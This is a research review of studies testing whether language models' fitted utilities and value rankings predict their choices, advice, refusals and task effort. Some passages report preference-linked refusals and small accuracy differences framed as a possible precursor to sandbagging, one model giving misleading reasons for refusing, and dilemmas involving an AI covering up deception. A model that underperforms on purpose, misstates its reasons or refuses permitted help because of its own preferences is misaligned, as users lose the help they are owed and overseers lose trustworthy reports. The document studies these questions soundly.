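In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested context effects on a larger scale, with 12 models and 100 products. The models chose between a standard version of a product and a premium one with a better description and a higher price. The prompt presented the purchase either as a pleasure, such as a treat after earning a small reward, or as a practical task, such as replacing something that had run out. All 12 models chose the premium version more often when the purchase was presented as a pleasure, and the average model was more than twice as likely to do so.

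Many of these cues tell the model something about what the buyer wants. Someone who is "considering an upgrade" probably wants a better product, so recommending one is good service, not a failure of consistency. The payment cue is a cleaner test because the cost is the same whether the buyer pays with a gift card or from a checking account, and the buyer keeps any unspent balance either way. The gift card still raised the rate of premium choices by 36%, compared with 248% for the treat cue.

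Cues had smaller effects when a model already had a clear favorite without them. Sun and colleagues also found this pattern in the gaps between the models' logits, which have no ceiling, so the limited room for a 99% choice rate to rise does not fully explain it. Fitted utilities should therefore transfer best to new contexts for pairs with a clear favorite, which are also the easiest to predict in the original context.

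Earlier questions in the prompt can have a similar effect. The researchers placed eight other shopping questions before a test question that had no cue. When all eight had practical cues, seven open-weight models chose the premium version 49% of the time on average. When all eight had pleasure cues, the rate was 74%, even though the earlier questions involved different products and showed no choices. A prediction about one question may therefore depend on what came earlier in the conversation.

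Larger models were not reliably more stable. Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive to the cues as Gemma 3 4B, while the two larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. Reasoning before answering didn't reduce the effect of the cues in any of the four Qwen models, and increased it in two. Reasoning brought the exchange rates between lives closer to 1, but it doesn't reduce context effects in general. It may help most when the model can apply a principle, such as equal treatment, that settles the question.

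### What a utility that depends on context can predict

Khan and colleagues interpret the instability as a sign that models largely construct their answers in response to the question's format. On this view, a preference that changes with the wording never existed. This fits the ties that GPT-4o gave on the five-point scale, but it doesn't explain why so much of the models' behavior is orderly. In the shopping experiment, every model whose logits the researchers could analyze responded negatively to price and positively to quality under both kinds of cue. Human choices also depend on framing, and people share less with strangers as social distance grows, yet few researchers conclude from this that people have no preferences.

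The alternative is to let utility depend on the context as well as the outcome. Sun and colleagues test a theory of this kind, developed for human choice, in which the utility of product $j$ is

$$u_j = \alpha_Q q_j - \alpha_P p_j$$

where $q_j$ is the product's quality, $p_j$ its price, and $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_P$ are weights that depend on the context. According to the theory, a pleasure cue makes the buyer more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price. The models' choice rates moved as it predicts, but both sensitivities changed in the predicted direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. In 12% both moved the wrong way, and in the rest only one was right. For a new cue, a researcher could guess that premium choices will become more common, but would have to measure the weights again to predict how the model will respond to a price increase.

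The more freely utilities can vary with context, the less a fit can predict about new contexts. Suppose a researcher has 500 outcomes and describes contexts by five yes-or-no features, such as whether the model is acting as an adviser, which gives 32 possible contexts. If each context has its own set of utilities, the fit has 16,000 numbers, and data from 31 contexts can't predict choices in the last one. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the utility of each outcome, the fit needs only 3,000 numbers and makes predictions for untested combinations of features.

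The dictator game shows what happens when the context can change the utility without limit. Cook and colleagues describe player A's utility as

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha\max(1-2p,\,0) - \beta\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

where $\alpha$ measures the dislike of keeping more than half and $\beta$ the dislike of giving away more than half. They write that this formula, combined with random noise, could rationalize "essentially any observed behavior". Without noise, the best offer is an even split if $\alpha$ is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Their estimate for Llama 4 Scout is about 2.6, though it is imprecise, so the fit predicts an even split. In the currency trade Scout offers nothing, which requires an $\alpha$ below 0.5. Letting $\alpha$ change with the story accommodates both results, but only for someone who has already seen both sets of offers.

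## From abstract preferences to described situations and conversations

The shopping questions and the dictator game kept the products or payoffs fixed and changed the story around them. A harder test is to use a model's abstract choices, such as whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, to predict what it picks or writes when a situation brings several values into conflict. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that exchange rates shift by large factors across deployment contexts even when the 50 outcomes stay the same, though rankings stay mostly stable. A dilemma introduces new outcomes as well, so predicting the choice also requires a rule for deciding which values each action serves.

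### Favorites in free text

The mildest version of this test changes little more than the answer format. Mazeika and colleagues asked models questions such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire, let them answer in their own words, and checked whether they named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so on just over 60% of questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 36.6%.

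Chance depends on the number of options per question, which the paper doesn't report. It would be 50% with two options and 5% with twenty. A museum has many paintings, so 60% is probably far above chance. But a model would get a high score if it named the most famous painting in free text and picked the more famous one in A-or-B questions, even if it had no preference among the paintings.

The other 40% of answers don't show that the utilities failed. A random utility model predicts that the favorite will often lose when it has many rivals. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to several options as

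$$P(x) = \frac{e^{\theta_x}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options. If one painting scores 2 higher than each of four others, it beats any one of them 88% of the time but wins a five-way choice only 65% of the time. With nine such rivals it wins 45% of the time. A score of 60% could therefore be about what the utilities predict, or well below it. Comparing each answer with its predicted probability would settle this.

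Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate their simulated citizen panels, which raised its agreement with the majority votes to 90.6%. They then repeated the free-text test, and the model's answers matched its new highest-utility options 30.0% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities. It would be strong evidence if the training had changed which options had the highest utility on the free-text questions and the model's answers had changed to match. If those options stayed the same, the result shows only that the training didn't change most of these answers.

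### Sixteen values in 3,000 dilemmas

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LitmusValues, which ranks a model's values by its choices in described situations. It covers 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness, care and creativity, drawn from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. To create the situations, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand 1,040 yes-or-no questions about risky behavior into more than 10,000 dilemmas, then randomly selected 3,000 for a dataset called AIRiskDilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another is overstating how well an experimental drug works. Reporting this would serve truthfulness, but terminally sick children would die without the drug.

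Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labeled the values that support each action. If a model reports the deception, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The wins and losses from all 3,000 dilemmas give each value an Elo rating, in effect a Bradley–Terry score on the scale used in chess. These ratings are a kind of fitted utility over values instead of outcomes.

To get an abstract ranking, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose directly between every pair of values, in both orders and with five phrasings. The rank correlation between the abstract and dilemma rankings is −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. For both models, privacy ranks 14th in the abstract questions and first in the dilemmas. With 16 items, a rank correlation must have a magnitude of about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so these results give no evidence that the abstract ranking predicts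 the dilemma ranking, but they also don't show that it predicts the reverse order.

Each model's abstract rankings agree moderately across the five phrasings, and its dilemma rankings agree somewhat better across five kinds of setting, so noise is not the main reason the two differ. A more likely reason is that the abstract questions don't say how much of each value is at stake. If the privacy dilemmas mostly involve serious intrusions for small gains, a model will often choose privacy even if it gives privacy less weight in general. The leading model from each developer ranks privacy first or second and puts creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. We would expect this similarity if the dilemmas largely determine the ranking, although similar training could also produce it.

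The ranking also depends on who is affected. Averaged over ten models, justice ranks 6.9 places higher when it concerns humans than when it concerns other AI systems, and communication ranks 6.3 places lower.

People show a similar gap to language models between the values they state and the choices they make. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard psychological questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The models then chose among four actions in 15,000 questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts, mostly from people seeking advice. The values measured by the questionnaire and those reflected in the choices had an average correlation of 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests.

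The profiles from the Reddit questions are nearly identical across models, with correlations of at least 0.99, and the models' average profile correlates at 0.99 with the human average. Individual people's profiles vary far more than the models' do. This close agreement among models suggests that their choices partly reflect which actions are good advice. An action written to express benevolence is usually better advice than one written to express a desire for power, and a model can recognize this regardless of its questionnaire answers.

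### Do value ratings predict safety?

Chiu and colleagues also compared the dilemma ratings with scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist requests for help with harms such as cybercrime, biological weapons and misinformation. The dilemmas contain no such requests. Across 28 models, models with higher ratings for privacy, truthfulness and respect tended to be safer (rank correlations of 0.51, 0.43 and 0.40), while models with higher ratings for care, learning and sustainability tended to be less safe (−0.48, −0.49 and −0.55). The other ten values did not correlate significantly with the scores.

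A rank correlation of 0.51 means that, of two models picked at random, the one that rates privacy higher is also safer about two times in three. This could help a developer decide which models to examine first. But a correlation between models doesn't show which requests a particular model will refuse, or that its privacy rating causes the refusals. More safety training might raise both the privacy rating and the refusal rate. Many of the 28 models also come from the same families, so the effective sample size is smaller than 28.

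The researchers report that actions in the dilemmas associated with truthfulness carry a 78% lower risk of power seeking. This is weaker evidence of prediction, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labeled both the values and the risks of each action.

### Why dropping neutral answers helps and then hurts

*Mind the Gap* repeated the comparison of abstract and dilemma rankings with 24 models, and in some versions let them answer "equal" or "depends". When models had to choose a side in both kinds of question, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely from model to model, and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing neutral answers only in the abstract questions raised Llama's correlation to about 0.7 and also raised those of most other models. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well brought many models' correlations to near zero or below.

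Both effects occur because the researchers left every neutral answer out of the rankings. Suppose a model has firm preferences in 7 of the 15 comparisons that involve each value. Honesty wins five of its seven and loyalty wins four. If the model must also answer the other eight comparisons and picks arbitrarily, loyalty will come out ahead about 23% of the time and tie with honesty another 17%. If it can answer "equal" instead, only the firm comparisons count, and honesty always comes out ahead. The abstract ranking is then less noisy and can better predict the forced dilemma choices.

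The same rule can remove most of the dilemmas, since some Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all of them. If a model decides only 5% of the 3,000 dilemmas, 150 remain. Even if each one sets a single value against another, a value appears only about 19 times, and its win rate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The ranks of values with similar win rates would then be mostly due to chance. The remaining dilemmas are also unlikely to be typical, since a model may decide only when the facts strongly favor one action. A correlation near zero here doesn't show that the abstract ranking fails to predict choices.

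The correlation of 0.7 needs a similar qualification. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions, so the ranking covers at most about half of the comparisons. An answer of "equal" still indicates that two values are close together, and extensions of the Bradley–Terry model can include ties. An answer of "depends" is harder to include, since it implies that the two values have no fixed order. If a ranking that leaves out these answers predicts choices well, that result applies only to the part of the model's values that can be ranked.

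*Mind the Gap* then put each model's own abstract ranking in its instructions and told it always to favor the higher value. This rarely brought the dilemma choices closer to the ranking, and for the Claude models it made the match worse. The mismatch is unlikely to come mainly from a failure to recognize the values, because four models in Huang and colleagues' study picked the action that best reflected a named value 88.7% of the time. Applying 16 ranked values to actions that each serve several of them is harder. *Mind the Gap* reports that a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

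Liu and colleagues also found that models shifted from protective values, such as avoiding harm, toward personal ones, such as the user's autonomy, when they no longer had to choose between two options. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) likewise reports notable differences between models' ratings on a five-point scale and their open-ended answers. A value ranking fitted to forced choices in dilemmas may therefore mispredict what the same model writes when it can answer freely.

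### From a principle to a case

*Alignment Revisited* uses forced choices throughout and varies how specific the question is. It first asks a model about a general principle, in ten paraphrases, and then presents scenarios in which each option corresponds to following or breaking that principle. The deviation is

$$D = \left|\,P(A \mid \text{context}) - P(A)\,\right|$$

where $P(A)$ is how often the model endorses principle $A$ in general and $P(A \mid \text{context})$ is how often it chooses in line with $A$ in the scenarios. Over 23 principles, the average deviation is 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorses a principle 90% of the time but follows it 53% of the time has a deviation of 0.37. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, even though they had asked for a forced choice.

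Some of these deviations are consistent with a single utility function. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it swerved a car into one person to spare five pedestrians, but it refused to swerve into two people to spare five. If causing a death counts three times as much as allowing one, the deaths from swerving weigh 3 in the first case and 6 in the second, while the deaths from staying on course weigh 5 in both. The same weights would explain both choices, although the principle GPT-4.1 agreed with was too coarse to predict the refusal.

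For other questions, the general version and the scenarios measure different things. One general question is about human behavior, specifically whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the scenarios, the model chooses a date while playing a character. GPT-4.1 picked the more attractive person as Peter and the higher earner as Kate, which reveals a gender stereotype. But its choice as Kate doesn't contradict a preference, because it never stated one when answering the general question.

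*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) avoids both problems by using the same scenario for the judgment and the choice. The model judges which option a character should choose in one call and plays that character in another. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the wait is below 30, and three jobs depend on the money, including Dana's. OLMo-3 7B, an open-weight model, consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure. When it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

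In the scenarios that passed screening, OLMo-3 went against its own judgment about one time in five, more often than in matched versions without the pressure. Its abstract values can't explain these mismatches, since it had already judged each case in full detail. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar gap between judgment and choice. Tulu 3, which a different developer trained from the same Llama base model, has no detectable gap, and neither does Qwen2.5 7B. Whether a model's judgment predicts its choice therefore depends at least partly on post-training.

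The models also reasoned in writing before they judged, but answered with a single letter when they acted. When OLMo-3 and Llama reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved back toward their judgments, so part of the gap may come from answering without reasoning first. Reasoning didn't always make the choices more humane. In scenarios where a written rule would harm someone absent, it made OLMo-3 more likely to follow the rule.

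### Rankings fitted to what models write

Another approach skips abstract questions and fits the ranking to written replies. Tim used data from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), which generated over 300,000 scenarios involving conflicts between values. Tim's subset has 43,960 questions, each of which lets a reply express either of two values from a list of 3,302, such as "copyright respect" and "dramatic craft". An automated grader scored how strongly each reply expressed each of the two values. Tim then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons, with an extra term for questions that nudge the language model toward one value.

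To test the rankings, Tim repeatedly fitted them to 90% of the questions and predicted the answers to the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4. It was 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, compared with 92.0% on Mazeika and colleagues' A-or-B questions about outcomes. The items differ, so GPT-4o's drop doesn't measure the effect of free text alone. Each value also appears in only about 27 questions on average, and the grader adds its own errors.

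Sparse data can't easily explain why Grok-4 is so much more predictable than o4-mini, since the questions were similar. Grok-4 may have stronger preferences, as Tim suggests, or its replies may express one value so clearly that the grader makes fewer mistakes. Chance is also a weak baseline for questions that nudge the model toward one value. Always predicting that value might do well, and comparing the ranking with this baseline would show how much the ranking improves predictions.

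These rankings differ between models, unlike the near-identical profiles from the Reddit questions. For example, Claude's and Grok's rankings are negatively correlated. Tim therefore used Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, to test whether the rankings predict behavior in longer conversations. An AI auditor talked with four of the more predictable models, probing one pair of values at a time, and a grader scored how much each model expressed the two values over the whole conversation.

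The test covered 20 pairs of values, with four conversations each. Within each model, the value the ranking favored won more often than chance. The match was weakest for GPT-4.1-mini, whose predicted preferences were also weaker. It scores "dramatic craft" 1.73 higher than "narrative restraint", which implies dramatic craft wins 85% of the time. For Grok-4 the gap is 7.10, which implies more than 99.9%. The rankings predicted differences between models less reliably, succeeding for some pairs of models but not others. Since the test used pairs with large predicted gaps, it mainly shows that strong tendencies carry over from single replies to conversations.

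In a last experiment, Tim wrote ten requests that a model might or might not refuse, then rewrote them to include one of that model's highest-ranked values. If the values governed refusals, the models should have refused the rewritten versions less often. Overall they didn't, either on these requests or on a larger set that Claude generated. The one exception was Grok-4 on the generated requests (p = 0.02), which could be chance given the number of comparisons.

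Tim suggests that training may instill firm rules about refusing that override other values. A simpler explanation for the null result may also be that the requests mentioned a value without giving the model a way to serve it by complying. In that case, even a perfect value ranking would predict no change. A better test would use requests where complying promotes the value.

A model's stated values don't reliably predict what it writes, even when it explicitly reasons about those values first. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared stated values with generated dialogue in 4,941 scenarios and found consistent mismatches. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue improved the match more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

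### When self-reports predict behavior

A question about one specific behavior may predict that behavior better than a general ranking does. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* with 11 models and two kinds of questionnaire. One measures the Big Five, broad personality traits such as conscientiousness. The other follows the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts an action from a person's intentions and attitudes toward that action. On the second questionnaire, a model reports whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game, rather than whether it is cautious in general.

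The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and instructions, and checked whether runs with stronger self-reports also showed more of the matching behavior. The table gives the average within-model correlation for the specific questionnaire, both when the self-report and the task are in the same conversation and when they are in separate ones.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
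|---|---|---|
| Honesty (well-calibrated confidence) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (yielding to others' opinions) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the correlation between a model's stated intentions and its behavior averages 0.40 across the first three tasks, close to the 0.47 found in studies of people. Big Five scores had correlations of at most 0.07 with behavior on the same tasks. For implicit bias the correlation is negative, so models gave more stereotyped answers in runs where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. The self-report still helps predict behavior on that task, but taking it at face value would lead to the wrong prediction.

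Self-reported sycophancy no longer correlates with behavior because the questionnaire changes the behavior. The researchers compared how sycophantic each model was under the same settings with and without the questionnaire earlier in the conversation. The average correlation between the two was −0.02, and for Qwen 235B it was −0.96, an almost complete reversal. The self-reports were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59. The questionnaire barely affected implicitly biased behavior, for which the correlation was 0.98.

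Separate conversations are therefore the fairer test for anyone who wants to question a model first and use it later. *Alignment Revisited* also uses separate conversations, since a model that can see its earlier answer may keep its later answer consistent with it. When all the tasks were pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models personas, hoping that a fixed character would link the two conversations. The personas made self-reports more stable in 75% of model-task combinations. But they did not restore a positive correlation for any of the nine models that had lost it, and they lowered the correlation for honesty from 0.53 to 0.38.

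## Whether preferences show in advice, refusals and effort

In a dilemma several values compete, so a wrong prediction may only mean that another value outweighed the one being tested. Two experiments from 2026 avoid this problem by attaching one ranked item at a time to an ordinary request for help. A model that ranks one cause above another might recommend that cause to a donor, refuse less often to help with it, or work harder when the cause stands to gain. There is good evidence that rankings affect recommendations and refusals, but very little that they affect effort.

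### Advice to a donor

At the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured how five leading language models rank 72 entities. They call the models A to E and replace the type of entity with a placeholder, though one of their prompts refers to organizations. For all 2,556 pairs, five times each, they asked which entity has the most positive impact on the world. Each entity's rating in one round of comparisons is

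$$R = 1500 + 32\,(W - E)$$

where $W$ is its number of wins and $E$ the number expected if all entities were equally good. Every entity starts each round at 1500, so $E$ is always half of its 71 comparisons. The rating therefore depends only on how often the entity wins, like a Borda count. This is simpler than a Bradley–Terry fit, but the study only uses the order of the ratings, which should be much the same.

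A simulated user then says they have won \$1,000 in the lottery and asks which of two entities to give it to. In a second version, the user has \$100,000 and asks the model to divide it among a list of entities. The table shows how closely each result follows the model's ranking of the entities. Positive numbers mean higher-ranked entities get more recommendations, more money, fewer refusals or more accurate work.

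| Rank correlation with the pairwise ranking | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a list by impact | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Donation advice on pairs | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sums allocated | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fewer refusals to give donation advice | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy on reading questions | 0.15* | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.10* |
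| Fewer refusals on reading questions | none | none | 0.69 | −0.54 | 0.23* |

An asterisk marks correlations that are not statistically significant, and "none" means that the model never refused.

The correlations with donation advice are very high, but most donors want their money to do good, so asking where to give it is nearly the same as asking which entity has the best impact. The prompt for the \$100,000 specifies "more donated to more useful" entities. In all five models, the pairwise ranking matches the pairwise donation advice better than it matches the model's own ranking of a list by impact. Switching from pairs to a list therefore changed the order more than switching from impact to donations did, though the list contained only 36 of the entities.

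These results still help predict what advice a model will give. They are weaker evidence that the model has preferences, because a model that only had beliefs about which organizations do the most good would give the same advice. To check that the rankings weren't arbitrary, Slama and colleagues had the models sort the same entities alphabetically. The models did so almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order was unrelated to the ranking by impact. This rules out a habit of putting the entities in the same order whatever the question, but it doesn't show whether the ranking by impact reflects preferences or beliefs.

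### Refusals

The models often declined to recommend either entity. To get enough answers for the advice results, Slama and colleagues included the opening words of an answer in the prompt, which made refusals rare. To study refusals, they repeated each question until the model named one of the two entities, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts for entities they ranked lower.

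Models with similar correlations can differ greatly in the size of the effect. According to the study's regressions, Model D needs about 70 more attempts for a pair of entities that are both one standard deviation below average than for a pair that are both one standard deviation above. For Model A the difference is about 1.4 attempts, although its correlation is almost as high (0.57 compared with 0.66). A user would hardly notice the effect in Model A but might never get a recommendation between two low-ranked entities from Model D. In every model, pairing two low-ranked entities also causes more refusals than the sum of their separate effects.

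Refusing is less like ranking than giving advice is, so this result goes further beyond the original question. But controversy could explain the link between low rank and refusal. If the low-ranked organizations are the controversial ones, and developers train models to stay neutral on controversial subjects, the two would go together even if the ranking didn't influence refusals. Some of the stated reasons fit this explanation. Appeals to neutrality appeared in 92% of Model B's refusals, and across the models, they made up a larger share of refusals for low-ranked entities. For higher-ranked entities, the stated reason was more often that the choice was a personal decision for the user. A ranking can predict refusals well under either explanation, but if controversy is the cause, it might fail for an uncontroversial organization that a model ranks low.

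### Reading questions and longer tasks

Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, to test whether models also work better for causes they favor. The user says that a correct answer will win \$1,000 in a competition and that the money will go to a named entity. Each model answered 9,427 questions for each of the 72 entities.

Models B and C were more accurate when a higher-ranked entity stood to gain, Model D was less accurate, and Models A and E showed no significant relationship. The same pattern appeared in a separate set of 3,270 questions, so it is probably not due to chance. Before running the experiment, the researchers committed to calling an effect in two models "weak" evidence that preferences affect performance.

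The effect is also tiny. Model C's accuracy rises from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Its correlation of 0.64 is high only because averaging over thousands of questions per entity removes most of the noise. The ranking predicts fairly well which entities will have slightly higher averages, but it is almost no help in predicting whether Model C will answer a given question correctly. Models B and C were more accurate when the prompt promised a donation, whichever entity it named, than when it promised none, and this difference may be larger than the effect of the choice of entity.

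Models C and D, the two with significant results for both refusals and accuracy, were less accurate for the entities they refused more often. When the researchers removed the words that discourage refusals, Model C refused more often to answer reading questions for low-ranked entities, and Model D for high-ranked ones. Perhaps a model gives slightly worse answers when the prompt pushes it to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. This can't explain Model B, which never refused these questions but was still more accurate for entities it preferred.

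The stated reasons for these refusals were sometimes misleading. When the prize would go to an entity it ranked low, Model C more often refused on the grounds that answering would be cheating, although the competition was the same for every entity.

Slama and colleagues found no effect on two sets of longer tasks in which models could run code and search the web. They used 53 of the easiest questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, and 16 of the easier hacking challenges from Cybench. Each model attempted every task five times for each of its five most and five least preferred entities, making 1,325 GAIA attempts and 400 Cybench attempts for each group of five.

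These tests could only have detected large effects. If a model solves half the tasks and the attempts are independent, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 2 percentage points on GAIA and 3.5 on Cybench. Reliably detecting an effect as small as Model C's on BoolQ would take about 100,000 attempts per group. When the BoolQ data were restricted to the same ten entities, only Model C still had a significant effect. No model's results on the longer tasks differed significantly from its results on BoolQ. The study therefore gives no reason to think that preferences matter less in complex tasks than in simple ones.

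Slama and colleagues posted the preprint in February 2026 and later published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The later abstract has the same findings but frames them more cautiously. In the preprint's abstract, they present behavior driven by preferences as a possible precondition for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In the later abstract, they add that the study does not directly measure sandbagging and that the accuracy differences are below one percentage point. They also describe the simulated users as having priorities that match or conflict with the model's preferences, but the preprint's donation prompts state no such priorities apart from the request to give more to more useful entities. Advice that followed the model's ranking against a user's stated priorities would be much better evidence of a preference than advice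 to a user who stated none.

### A prize for good writing

Extra effort is hard to see in a yes-or-no answer. Zhou and Ackerman instead used four writing tasks: persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, postmortems of technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. They gave these tasks to the seven models whose fitted utilities had predicted held-out choices very accurately.

The experiment compares pairs of prompts that differ only in what a sponsor will fund if the text wins a competition. For example, both prompts might ask for an essay arguing that cities should replace street parking with bike lanes. In one prompt, the prize is an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, such as saving 60 giant pandas, and in the other it is from the bottom third. If the texts written for high-ranked outcomes are consistently better, the promised outcome must be the reason.

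Three other language models judged each pair in both orders, without information about the prizes. The panel declared a tie in 54% of the 8,400 pairs, and the win rates exclude these ties.

The same procedure tested three other changes to the prompt. In the first, both prompts offered to fund healthcare at a children's hospital, but one ended by urging the model to write the best text it could. In the second, one prompt described the model as "world-class" at the task and the other as "skilled". In the third, one prompt attached a harmful outcome, such as research into biological weapons that target ethnic groups, and the other mentioned no sponsor. The table shows how often the first text in each comparison won.

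| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High- vs. low-utility outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Urged to do its best vs. not urged | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" vs. "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs. none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

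The 95% confidence interval for the high-utility side is 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is consistent with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome, while urging the model to do its best helped in 25 of them. The interval includes effects up to about an eighth as large as that of urging. The experiment therefore rules out fitted utilities as a major influence on how well these models write, though effects as small as those on BoolQ remain possible.

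### Why the other comparisons matter

On its own, a 51% win rate could mean that the models can't vary the quality of their writing, that the judges can't see the difference, or that nothing about the competition affects it. Urging the models to write better had a large effect, which rules out the first two. But urging is an instruction, so a model that only follows instructions would respond to it and still be unaffected by the prize.

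The role comparison is closer to a test of subtle influences, because its two prompts differ only in how they describe the model's skill and neither asks for more effort. Changing the description significantly improved the writing in 10 of the 28 combinations. So the judges could notice a preference's effect even if it were weaker than that of a direct order.

The harmful outcomes matter most, because they appear in the same place as the pandas. Even after the researchers removed outright refusals, the texts were worse than those written with no sponsor. The essays, for example, were about 15 words shorter. The models therefore do process the sentence about the sponsor, and its content can affect how well they write. However, developers specifically train models to avoid assisting with biological weapons, and the text alone may trigger that training. A response to an extreme harm doesn't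 show that an ordinary preference could have the same effect.

Zhou and Ackerman also compared the texts directly, to guard against quirks in the judging. They tracked 59 features, such as length, vocabulary and depth of argument, and counted how many moved in the direction the judges tend to favor. Urging moved 88% of the features that way, the "world-class" cue 66%, high-utility outcomes 53%, which is about what chance would produce, and harmful outcomes only 41%. Urging also made postmortems about 66 words longer. Because the judges tend to favor longer texts, some of the 76.8% may reflect length more than quality. This is not a serious problem for a test of effort, since writing more is one way to try harder.

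### Would a motivated writer have passed?

Both outcomes in a pair can be worth working for. If extra care raises the chance of winning by $\Delta p$, its expected benefit is

$$\Delta p\,\big(U(\text{prize}) - U(\text{no prize})\big)$$

A person has to weigh this benefit against the trouble of writing carefully, but careful writing has no obvious downside for a language model, so the model should do its best for any outcome that is better than nothing. In three of the four domains, even the low-ranked outcomes save someone or something from dying. A model that cared a great deal about people might therefore write equally good essays to save one person and to save 1,000, and the essay for the higher-utility outcome would win half the time. The fitted utilities can't show which outcomes are better than nothing, because adding the same number to every utility leaves the predictions unchanged.

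The comparison with an empty prompt is therefore more informative than the main result. Zhou and Ackerman compared texts written for outcomes across the whole range of utilities with texts written for the same competition with no prize. Higher utility did not lead to a higher win rate, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing. Texts written for high-utility outcomes won only 48.6% of the time against texts written for the children's hospital prompt without urging. Adding urging to the hospital prompt did improve the texts, so the models had room to do better.

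Policies are different because a model may consider some of them worse than nothing. Most of the seven models rank a nationwide abortion ban last, and a model that cared about the result should write a worse essay to avoid funding it. The data contain a hint of this, as the high-utility side won 57.3% of the time in the 10% of pairs with the largest utility gaps. A post about the experiment, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, attributes this entirely to policies, and apparently to worse writing for the low-ranked ones. The paper finds no significant trend with gap size in any domain, so this could be chance. A good next experiment would compare the lowest-ranked policies directly with no prize.

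### Did the models believe in the prize?

One commenter on the post argued that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The researchers replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same prompts and did change the writing. They also had two other models read the reasoning that the writing models produced when allowed to think before answering. These two models rarely found signs of suspicion, and much more often found signs that the writing model took the prize seriously.

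The first reply doesn't show that the models believe the scenarios are real, because a model trained to avoid assisting with weapons may respond to a mention of them even in obvious fiction. The second reply is better evidence, but the main experiment ran with this reasoning turned off, and a model can have a doubt without mentioning it. The reader who raised the objection suggested examining the models' internal activations. A probe trained to distinguish real from fictional scenarios might help settle the question.

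Another possible problem is that the prompts tell the model not to mention the competition or the sponsor, and to focus "solely" on the topic of the text. Without this instruction, a stray reference to pandas would reveal the prize to the judges, but the instruction might also lead an obedient model to disregard the prize altogether. The harmful outcomes had an effect despite the instruction, though here too safety training could explain the difference.

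The outcomes may also have been too remote from the work. Another reader proposed a more natural link, in which a student asks for help with a class that leads to a career in saving giant pandas. The reader acknowledged that this would test how much the model values one person's career rather than a panda. The researchers answered that it is hard to make the link realistic without revealing what the user wants, because models easily pick up hints about this, and the hints also affect their behavior. A model told about the student's ambition might give better help simply because the class seems important to the user.

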